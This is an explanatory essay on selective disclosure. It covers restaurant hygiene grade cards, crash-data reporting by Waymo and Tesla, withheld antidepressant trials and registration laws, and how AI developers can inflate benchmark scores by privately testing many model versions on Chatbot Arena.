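Once the law required labels, the fattest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*, which relied on a Cornell University news article about the research, put the fall at roughly 5%. Shoppers can't have been assuming the worst of every unlabelled bottle, since they would then have learned nothing new from labels on the worst ones. But they need not have been naive, because a shopper who correctly assumed that an unlabelled dressing had the average fat content of the unlabelled group would also have bought less of the fattest ones after seeing the figures. Either way, the makers of the fattest dressings had gained from leaving them unlabelled.

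Other foods fit the theory less well. A chapter on voluntary labeling from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes Mojduszka and Caswell's study of food labels in 1992 and 1993. They found that almost all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads carried nutrition labels, whether or not the contents were healthy. Their results for other foods were largely inconclusive. Makers of unhealthy snacks were thus disclosing voluntarily, but labels had become too common to identify the better products.

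Restaurants in Los Angeles County provide a more direct test, because for a time some had to disclose their hygiene results and others could choose. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a card with their inspection result in the window, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while lower scores appeared as numbers. Each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule. In cities that had not adopted it, inspectors still issued the cards, but owners did not have to display them.

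Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspection records of 13,544 restaurants with their sales-tax data. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, hygiene did affect revenue, but mainly where restaurants had to display their cards.

| Card | Revenue change, compulsory display | Revenue change, voluntary display |
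|---|---|---|
| A | up 5.7% | up 3.3% |
| B | up 0.7% | not significantly different from A |
| C | down 1% | not significantly different from A |

When display was compulsory, an A was worth nearly $15,000 to a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000 a year. Under the voluntary rule, the data did not show that restaurants with a missing grade did worse than those with an A. The estimates for B and C restaurants were somewhat lower than for A restaurants, so diners may have penalized them slightly for poor grades or for not displaying a grade.

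Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood why some restaurants displayed no grade card. News coverage had stressed that the cards were compulsory without explaining that many cities let owners choose whether to display them. A diner who saw no card could therefore assume that the inspector had not come yet, and could mistake a restaurant hiding a bad grade for one that had not been graded. By the last quarter of 1998, that assumption was rarely true. About 4% of restaurants were still waiting for their first card, while 34% had one and were free to hide it.

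Restaurants' inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points where displaying the grade card was compulsory and 3.3 points where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie warned against treating the voluntary improvement as evidence of unraveling, because owners in those cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule that most of them would soon face. Without that prospect, the improvement would suggest unraveling, since owners who expected to gain from hiding a bad card would have had little reason to clean up.

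The study became famous for a different result, which is now in serious doubt. It found that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% and voluntary ones by 13%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, gathered more data and found that the 20% fall was not robust. Before grading began, southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. The researchers found the same "effect" when they applied the same method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. In an earlier working paper, Ho and colleagues wrote that a few outbreaks cause most of these hospital admissions, which makes false positives likely, and that better designs could not detect even a substantial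 benefit.

Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a 2019 reply, but reported that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of southern California. The neighbouring counties are the better comparison because the outbreak hit them too, so the 20% figure should not be used as evidence that disclosure protects health. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) continued the argument in November of that year. The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Firestone and Hedberg in which salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced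 grades, though other changes could have contributed.

The dispute is about illness and doesn't affect the revenue figures, which still suggest that diners responded to a bad grade in the window but hardly at all to a missing one.

### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla, two American developers of self-driving cars, have made different choices about what to disclose. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to pay attention. In June 2025 it also opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

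Waymo and Tesla must both report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has published the reports since it issued a standing order in 2021. The order allows a company to claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The files published during 2025 include Waymo's accounts of its crashes, but NHTSA withheld Tesla's as possible confidential business information.

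Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and its crash rates by city and severity, compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same places, and lets outsiders download the data. Tesla has long published a simpler figure, the average distance between crashes. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 7.44 million miles when drivers were using its Autopilot technology and one per 1.51 million miles when drivers weren't using it. Drivers use Autopilot heavily on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. The report did not separate highways from city streets, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the software.

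In 2025, Tesla defended its secrecy in a lawsuit that The Washington Post had brought against NHTSA to obtain the withheld information. Tesla told the court that rivals could use the information to judge each version of its software and count the crashes associated with it. Customers would need the same information to compare Tesla's progress with Waymo's, so Tesla may fear looking worse, but its argument doesn't prove that. A company with an excellent record might also want to keep its data from competitors.

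Waymo says it publishes to earn public trust, and its record so far also gives it a commercial reason to do so. But in January 2022 it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, from a member of the public who had requested them. Waymo argued that they were trade secrets, and a judge in Sacramento sided with it.

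It is hard to say whether disclosing less has lowered Tesla's market value. The company ended 2025 worth more than $1 trillion, even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that much of its value depends on self-driving. Investors evidently did not assume the worst. But that valuation also reflects cars, batteries and robots, and it might have been higher with fuller disclosure. Waymo has no share price of its own for comparison, and private investors who buy stakes in it can ask for figures that the public never sees.

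Passenger numbers are no easier to interpret. The two taxi services have differed in price, waiting time, territory and number of cars, and Tesla's car sales also reflect demand for the car itself. A fair test would need both services to operate in one city at similar prices, or Tesla to suddenly release its withheld reports, so that researchers could see whether demand changed. Without such a test, we can't tell whether customers or investors penalise the less open firm.

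Pressure from a rival may have led Tesla to disclose more. In October 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, publicly criticised companies that do not share safety data, and within weeks Tesla published more detailed figures for Full Self-Driving. Tesla could already have been planning the release, however.

### What makes silence costly

Buyers find silence easier to interpret when similar products come with test results. The USDA Economic Research Service describes this process in food advertising. If one brand advertises that it is low in fat, a rival low in both fat and salt will advertise both, and shoppers begin to wonder about brands that mention only one. The process is weaker when every product in a category has the same flaw. No egg producer gains by drawing attention to cholesterol, so the warning has to come from sellers of other foods. AI developers are in a similar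 position with faults that all their models share, such as inventing answers, until one developer reduces the fault enough to advertise the improvement.

Buyers also have to know that a test exists and that the firm could have taken it. Los Angeles diners knew about the cards but misunderstood which restaurants had to show them. Buyers are more likely to treat silence as bad news when a firm drops out of a test it used to take, because they can see that it was listed in earlier rounds, as were the security vendors that left a public test. An AI developer that has never reported a score on a new evaluation can more easily leave customers unsure whether it ran the evaluation.

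Buyers can easily compare results reported on a standard measure, such as the letter grades in restaurant windows. Waymo's crash rates and Tesla's distances between crashes are harder to compare because they describe different vehicles on different roads. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report the miles they drove, so its crash counts alone can't be converted into rates. A single grade also suits some products better than others. Phillip Leslie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grades would work less well for health plans, since one customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several qualities and buyers disagree about which matter, a firm with a good product may stay silent even if disclosure is free. Customers choose AI models for different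 reasons, such as speed, coding or caution, so they may have trouble interpreting a missing safety score.

When buyers act on a grade, the people who award it also come under pressure. Before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, restaurants' inspection scores were spread smoothly. Afterwards they bunched sharply at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

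## Drug trials that were withheld, and what registration laws changed

Researchers can rarely measure how many bad results an industry withholds, but they can for prescription drugs. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the controlled trials it has run for the proposed use, including those that went badly. The FDA later releases its reviews of these trials, so researchers can compare the results companies gave the FDA with those published in medical journals.

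The FDA also learns about each trial before it starts. The company files a plan that names the primary outcome, the main measure by which it will judge the drug. After the trial, it submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore can't switch to a measure on which the drug did better without the FDA noticing.

Antidepressants suit this comparison because about half of their trials fail. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, notes that depressed patients improve a great deal on placebo, and that the amount varies between trials. A drug with a modest benefit can therefore fail to beat placebo in any one trial, which leaves its manufacturer with many unwelcome results.

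### What the journals left out

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, approved between 1987 and 2004, with the journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and, when they found none, asked the manufacturer whether one existed. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers counted the first comparison with placebo in each article as that article's main result.

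| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable group includes trials in which the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones. A doctor who read every published article would have concluded that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, were positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, positive.

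Turner and his co-authors also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They compared effect sizes, where an effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

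Unpublished trials account for more than half of that gap. When the researchers used the FDA's figures but counted only the published trials, the effect size was 0.37. The rest of the gap, from 0.37 to 0.41, exists because the articles reported better results than the FDA did for the same trials.

The inflation could have changed decisions. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence had proposed 0.5 as the smallest effect size that would matter to patients. Ioannidis notes that four of the 12 drugs passed that cut-off in the journals and none did in the FDA's data, though he calls the cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

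All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner's team pooled each drug's trials, so the journal articles exaggerated the benefits of drugs that worked. The team could not tell why a given trial had gone unpublished. The company may never have written it up, or journals may have rejected it. The team also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished even though they had appeared in those articles.

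The FDA's public files have gaps too. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008) found that the files lacked average scores for nine antidepressant trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. They recovered the scores for four trials from a website that the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran, but had to leave two drugs out of their main analysis because the other five trials' scores were still missing. Ioannidis adds that such comparisons would not include a drug the FDA never approved. Both gaps probably make antidepressants look better than they are.

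Reports of trials for other kinds of drug show the same bias. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) examined 164 trials behind 33 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. Companies or investigators had published 78% of them. The FDA's reviews of the published trials included 43 primary outcomes that did not favour the new drug, and the articles omitted 20 of these. The overall conclusion changed between review and article in nine of 99 cases, each time in the drug's favour.

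### How unfavourable results disappear

Leaving a trial unpublished is only the first way to obscure a bad result. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74 and followed all 105 through four stages. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable.

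Of the 52 unfavourable trials, 27 were never published in a journal. Another ten were published as positive because their articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the primary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. The other 15 articles reported an unfavourable primary outcome.

Eleven of those 15 articles softened the negative result. Five had abstracts that concluded the drug worked. In one of these, a 1986 trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), the primary outcome was not statistically significant, yet the abstract described the drug's effect as significantly more marked than that of placebo. Five more abstracts used milder wording, such as that patients on the drug had at least scored numerically better. One article had no abstract but described a "trend for efficacy". Only four of the 77 published trials plainly reported that the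 drug had not beaten placebo.

Other researchers also cited negative trials less often, 32 times on average compared with 92 for positive ones. This made negative trials harder to find, because someone working through reference lists would mostly have come across positive ones.

These stages need different remedies. A public record of each trial and its primary outcome would reveal when a trial went unpublished or its primary outcome was changed. But it would do little about an abstract that makes the results sound better than they are, because such an abstract can be consistent with every number in the article.

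De Vries and colleagues also looked at psychotherapy, where no manufacturer has sales to protect, and found similar problems. Researchers had left unpublished 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and these 13 had much smaller effects than the published ones. In another set of 142 published articles, 49 had negative results, but only 12 abstracts concluded that the therapy was no better than the comparison. Authors and journals evidently prefer good news even without a commercial interest, so researchers need internal documents to show that a company hid results to protect its sales. Lawsuits and leaks produced such documents in one antidepressant case.

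### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in Study 329, a trial of 275 patients aged 12 to 18. The trial assigned each patient to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. The primary outcomes in the trial's plan were the change in a patient's score on a standard depression scale and the share of patients who improved by a set amount. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either.

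In an October 1998 position paper, the company advised staff on how to handle this result and a second unsuccessful trial in adolescents. It said that admitting the trials had not shown efficacy would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would damage paroxetine's profile. The company planned to publish the favourable findings from Study 329 and had no plans to publish the second trial. The Canadian Medical Association Journal made the position paper public in 2004.

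By then Study 329 had appeared in a leading child psychiatry journal. The 2001 article, by Martin Keller and colleagues, described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective for depressed adolescents. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) later compared the article with the trial plan and company documents. They found no significant benefit on the two primary or six secondary outcomes in the original plan. The company and its investigators had tested at least 19 more outcomes. Paroxetine had beaten placebo on four of the 27 in total, and the article emphasised those four.

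New York's attorney general sued GSK in June 2004 for concealing what it knew about paroxetine (Paxil) in young people. GSK denied wrongdoing but settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trials online. Kirsch and his co-authors found their four missing results on GSK's online register. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to promoting Paxil for patients under 18, as part of a $3 billion settlement that covered several drugs. Federal prosecutors alleged that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial.

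The 2001 article made paroxetine look both more effective and safer than it was. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial from its original records and again found that the drug worked no better than placebo. It counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, and one on placebo.

The position paper gives a commercial reason in the company's own words, but it covers only one drug at one company, so we can't infer from it how many of Turner's 23 unpublished trials have a similar explanation.

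### Trials that companies did not run

The FDA's files can reveal a trial that a company ran and hid, but not one it chose not to run. Companies have limited room to avoid testing before approval, because they can't sell a drug without showing that it works. They have more choice about what to compare the drug with and how quickly to test it again once it is on sale.

A company can often win approval by beating a placebo, without testing its drug against a competitor's. Goldberg and colleagues (2011) studied 197 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2010 and found that only 51% had data comparing them with another treatment at the time of approval. Some of the others treated rare diseases or conditions with no established drug, and without those the share rose to 70%.

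Drugs tend to look less effective when compared with rivals than with placebo. Ioannidis reports that trials of one antidepressant against another typically find little or no difference in effectiveness. The maker of an expensive new drug has little to gain from showing that it performs like a cheap old one. Such trials are not always rare, though. Ioannidis cites a review of trials of SSRIs, the class that includes Prozac and Paxil, which found 411 comparisons with placebo, 220 with an older class of antidepressant and 159 with other active treatments. These figures cover only the trials that researchers ran, so they don't show which ones companies avoided.

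A company can also make its drug more likely to win a trial by giving the control group a poor treatment. Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019) examined 95 cancer drug approvals that rested on randomised trials. In 16 of them (17%), the control group received worse treatment than was recommended at the time. Recommendations differ between countries and can change during a trial, so not every weak control was chosen to favour the drug.

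Companies also don't always have to show that a result holds up in a second trial. KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026) describes Stanford research that found more than two-thirds of new drug approvals in 2024 were based on a single study.

Trials after approval are riskier for the company because it already has sales to lose. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to establish whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails, but the company can keep selling it while the trial is unfinished.

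Many of these trials have run late. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues studied 177 follow-up trials that the FDA required for accelerated approvals between 2012 and mid-2021, and found that companies missed the due date for 54% of them, according to RAPS, a society for health regulatory professionals. In 2022 a federal inspector found that confirmatory trials had fallen behind their original schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs whose trials were unfinished, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*.

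Confirmatory trials can be delayed even when the company isn't stalling, because once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. In late 2022, Congress addressed this with a law that lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The law also speeds up withdrawals of approval and requires companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

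The backlog in early 2026 was modest. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue requirements that January. Half were less than about 4.6 months late, but seven were more than a year past their original due date. The count covers only unfinished trials, so it does not show whether companies now miss fewer deadlines than in Deshmukh's period. In July 2026 RAPS reported on a broader study that found companies had completed the studies required or promised at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and had published most of the results.

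Even one late study can matter greatly. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some of the FDA's own experts objected to approving it, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The FDA approved it in 2021 but in return required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to assess.

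### Registration and results laws

Reformers concentrated on the trials that companies did run. Their first remedy was registration, a public record of each trial and its primary outcome, made before anyone knows the results. The US government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004, the year of the Paxil lawsuit, a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The requirement began in 2005, and the registration rate rose by 73% within five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2008 paper.

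The editors could refuse an article, but they had no power over a company that did not want to publish. De Vries and colleagues note that many journals never adopted the rule and that others accepted trials registered late.

Congress went further in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which requires sponsors of most drug and device trials to register them and post the main results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Sponsors submit the results themselves, so they can't blame a missing result on a journal's lack of interest. The law doesn't cover the earliest safety trials or behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy. In the terms of the economic models, it is a mandatory disclosure rule and doesn't require sponsors to run trials.

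The law took about ten years to take full effect. Detailed regulations came into force on January 18, 2017, and extended results reporting to products that the FDA had not approved. The first results under those regulations were due a year later. Researchers at the University of Oxford built the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because the FDA did not publicly track compliance. The site treats January 2018 as the date when the law effectively began.

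DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used the Oxford data to measure compliance for 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though companies usually have more money at stake. This suggests many results were missing because of neglect or lack of staff rather than an effort to protect a product.

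In April 2026 the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, counting only trials that were very likely to fall under the law and had passed their deadline. The FDA and the Oxford researchers selected trials differently, so the two estimates do not establish a trend, but in both, roughly a third of the trials had no results.

On March 30, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results far too often, and said they had an ethical duty to publish results regardless of the effect on their share price. But the FDA's figures don't measure how often companies suppress results, because the letters also went to publicly funded researchers and to sponsors who may have submitted results that had not yet passed a quality check.

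The letters were reminders. Before imposing a fine, the FDA sends a preliminary notice and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor has another 30 days to respond. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gave the maximum penalty as $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 a day if they continue.

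The FDA has seldom gone beyond preliminary notices. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, counted 232 of them since 2013, along with eight notices of noncompliance and no fines. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists the same eight notices, the earliest dated April 2021, and records a response letter in six of the cases, which suggests that formal notices get sponsors' attention.

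In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). A preliminary FDA letter to Duchesnay concerned a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy.

By 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, according to the Oxford website. That figure is theoretical, since the daily penalty starts only after a sponsor has ignored a formal notice. Companies that withheld results have so far had little reason to fear a fine. Economists have warned that tougher enforcement of disclosure can discourage firms from testing. The risk is smaller for drugs because companies need trials to win approval, though it would be greater for comparisons and repeat studies that they aren't required to run.

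### Rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains what is wrong with the application. For many years the agency kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients relied on whatever the company chose to announce.

Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read its letters declining to approve drugs, compared 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no release, and in 13 more the release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. The letters contained 687 statements about the applications' deficiencies, and the releases included 93 of them (14%). The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, but only 19 of the matching releases disclosed this. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took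 the drug, and only one release mentioned it.

A company could reasonably leave minor technical complaints out of a short press release, but a request for a new trial matters to investors because it can delay a drug by years.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024. All were for drugs it later approved, so its reviews of them were already public. In September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new ones soon after sending them. The letters about unapproved drugs add more to the public record, because the FDA doesn't release its full review of a drug unless it approves it.

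The policy may not survive a legal challenge. According to a June 2026 RAPS report, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and the federal law that governs how agencies act.

### Older and newer antidepressants

Turner's 2022 study compared the 12 drugs in his original study with four that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. It covered 30 new trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA had again judged half of the trials positive.

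| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Unfavourable trials that journals reported as unfavourable | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The later paper's 11% is four such trials out of 37, slightly higher than the 2008 paper's three out of 36. The inflation for the newer drugs depends on which doses the analysis includes, and it fell to about zero when Turner and his co-authors counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no sign of selective reporting for the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine.

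The list of trials offers some support for registration. It gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 newer trials, and all 22 were published in journals. Of the eight without a number, six were not published, and the FDA had judged all six unfavourable.

But these groups also differed in ways other than registration. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could account for most of the pattern. The unpublished trials were also older. De Vries and colleagues, whose set of trials overlaps with this one, found that all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later appeared in journals, including nine unfavourable ones. The law required registration for only 14 of those 25, so it can't fully explain why they were all published, although the journals' rule may have influenced the others.

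Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in improving reporting. They concede that reporting might have improved substantially without the rules, because lawsuits and published research had drawn so much attention to antidepressants. Companies could once hide a trial with little fear that anyone would notice. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished.

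Registration did less to prevent results from being presented in a flattering way. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine each failed on the primary outcome. A single article pooled their results, used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. Turner and his co-authors pooled the FDA's figures for the same two trials and found no significant benefit, so pooling did not explain the article's result. The article did give the separate, non-significant results, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

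A register helps in such a case only if someone compares it with the article. Turner and colleagues prefer a system called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and accepts or rejects it before the results exist. Authors then have less reason to oversell their findings. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered this option, but few major medical journals did.

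## Selective reporting of AI test results

Publication bias misled doctors even where every published figure was accurate, because companies and authors chose which trials and outcomes to publish. AI developers can also choose which test results to publish, and researchers have nothing like the FDA's files to check the published results against. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Buyers who see that score may think the model is better than it is, even though the score is accurate.

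### The best of several attempts

If a developer builds ten equally good versions of a model and tests each one, their scores will still differ, because every test uses a limited number of questions and some versions will score higher by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the true value with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50, so the first few extra versions raise the highest score the most.

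If the true value is 70% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the developer can expect to report about 73%. If someone tested the winning version again on fresh questions, it would average 70%. Buyers could allow for the luck if they knew about the other nine attempts, so the developer misleads them just by omitting the number of attempts.

Choosing which tests to report can also make a model look better than its rival. If two equally good models take the same 20 tests, each will score higher on about ten by chance. Each developer can then publish a table of only the tests on which its own model scored higher, and both tables will be accurate.

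### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them. The ranking became the best-known comparison of chatbots, and developers whose models rank high get press coverage.

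*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers were entering many unreleased versions of their models in the Arena under code names, and that only the version they released had to appear in the ranking. Between January and March 2025, the researchers sampled contests on the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate ranking for models that read images, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, since a model can misidentify its developer. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete in the Arena.

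To see how much private testing could raise a score, the researchers simulated model versions that differed somewhat in quality. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from choosing the best of ten versions, but elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 from 20 versions. By the arithmetic above, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first figure and 27 for the second. In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. The simulation shows that selection can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much Meta or anyone else gained.

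Singh's team also checked this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which did well in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The second gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it probably comes from a real difference between the versions.

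LMArena correctly pointed out that Cohere's identical copies had overlapping margins of error (roughly 20 points either way) and that a gap of this size was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that can keep the higher score still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated that selecting the highest score adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The margins on Cohere's copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table shows how much a developer would gain from luck alone in each case.

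| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from picking the best | If the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 25 points |

Luck could therefore have given a developer in Meta's position something like 10 to 20 points, far less than 100. Even a small gain can matter at the top of the table, where models are often nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first.

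The gain also fades as people vote on the released model. If a model had 3,000 votes when its developer chose it and then collected 30,000 more, an 11-point gain would shrink to about one point. But developers announce a model's rank at launch, when the gain is largest. LMArena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. It said that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would now label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested ten would avoid the label and could still expect most of the gain.

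When the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and a model chosen this way does deserve its score with the Arena's voters. The ranking can still mislead if a rival entered only one version, or if the developer sells a different version from the one that earned the score. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that those two versions were the same.

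LMArena and the Cohere researchers also disagreed about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test several versions of a model. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. The Cohere researchers said that they learned only in November 2024, when they questioned LMArena, that others were testing several versions, and that they entered their own private versions for the experiment. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

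Testing private versions also gives a developer more Arena data. Singh's team found that by running three versions instead of one, they could collect 19.4% of the Arena's requests, up from 5.9%. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons, compared with 23.5% when there was none, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh's team consider ArenaHard a good substitute for the Arena because the two produce closely correlated results. If they are right, a developer can raise its Arena score a good deal without making its model much better at other tasks.

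LMArena's policy has always been to publish scores only for models the public can use. Meta therefore did not need to ask it to withhold the other 26 scores, and it would be wrong to conclude that Meta concealed bad results. Singh's team wanted LMArena to change that policy and publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

### How much hidden attempts matter

A developer that tests several versions of a model and reports the best score gains less when the versions are similar, because similar models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead over another model must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. A developer that tested only one version needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance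 difference between the two models. A developer that picked the best of 27 independent versions needs about 2.9. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, so the lead must be 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

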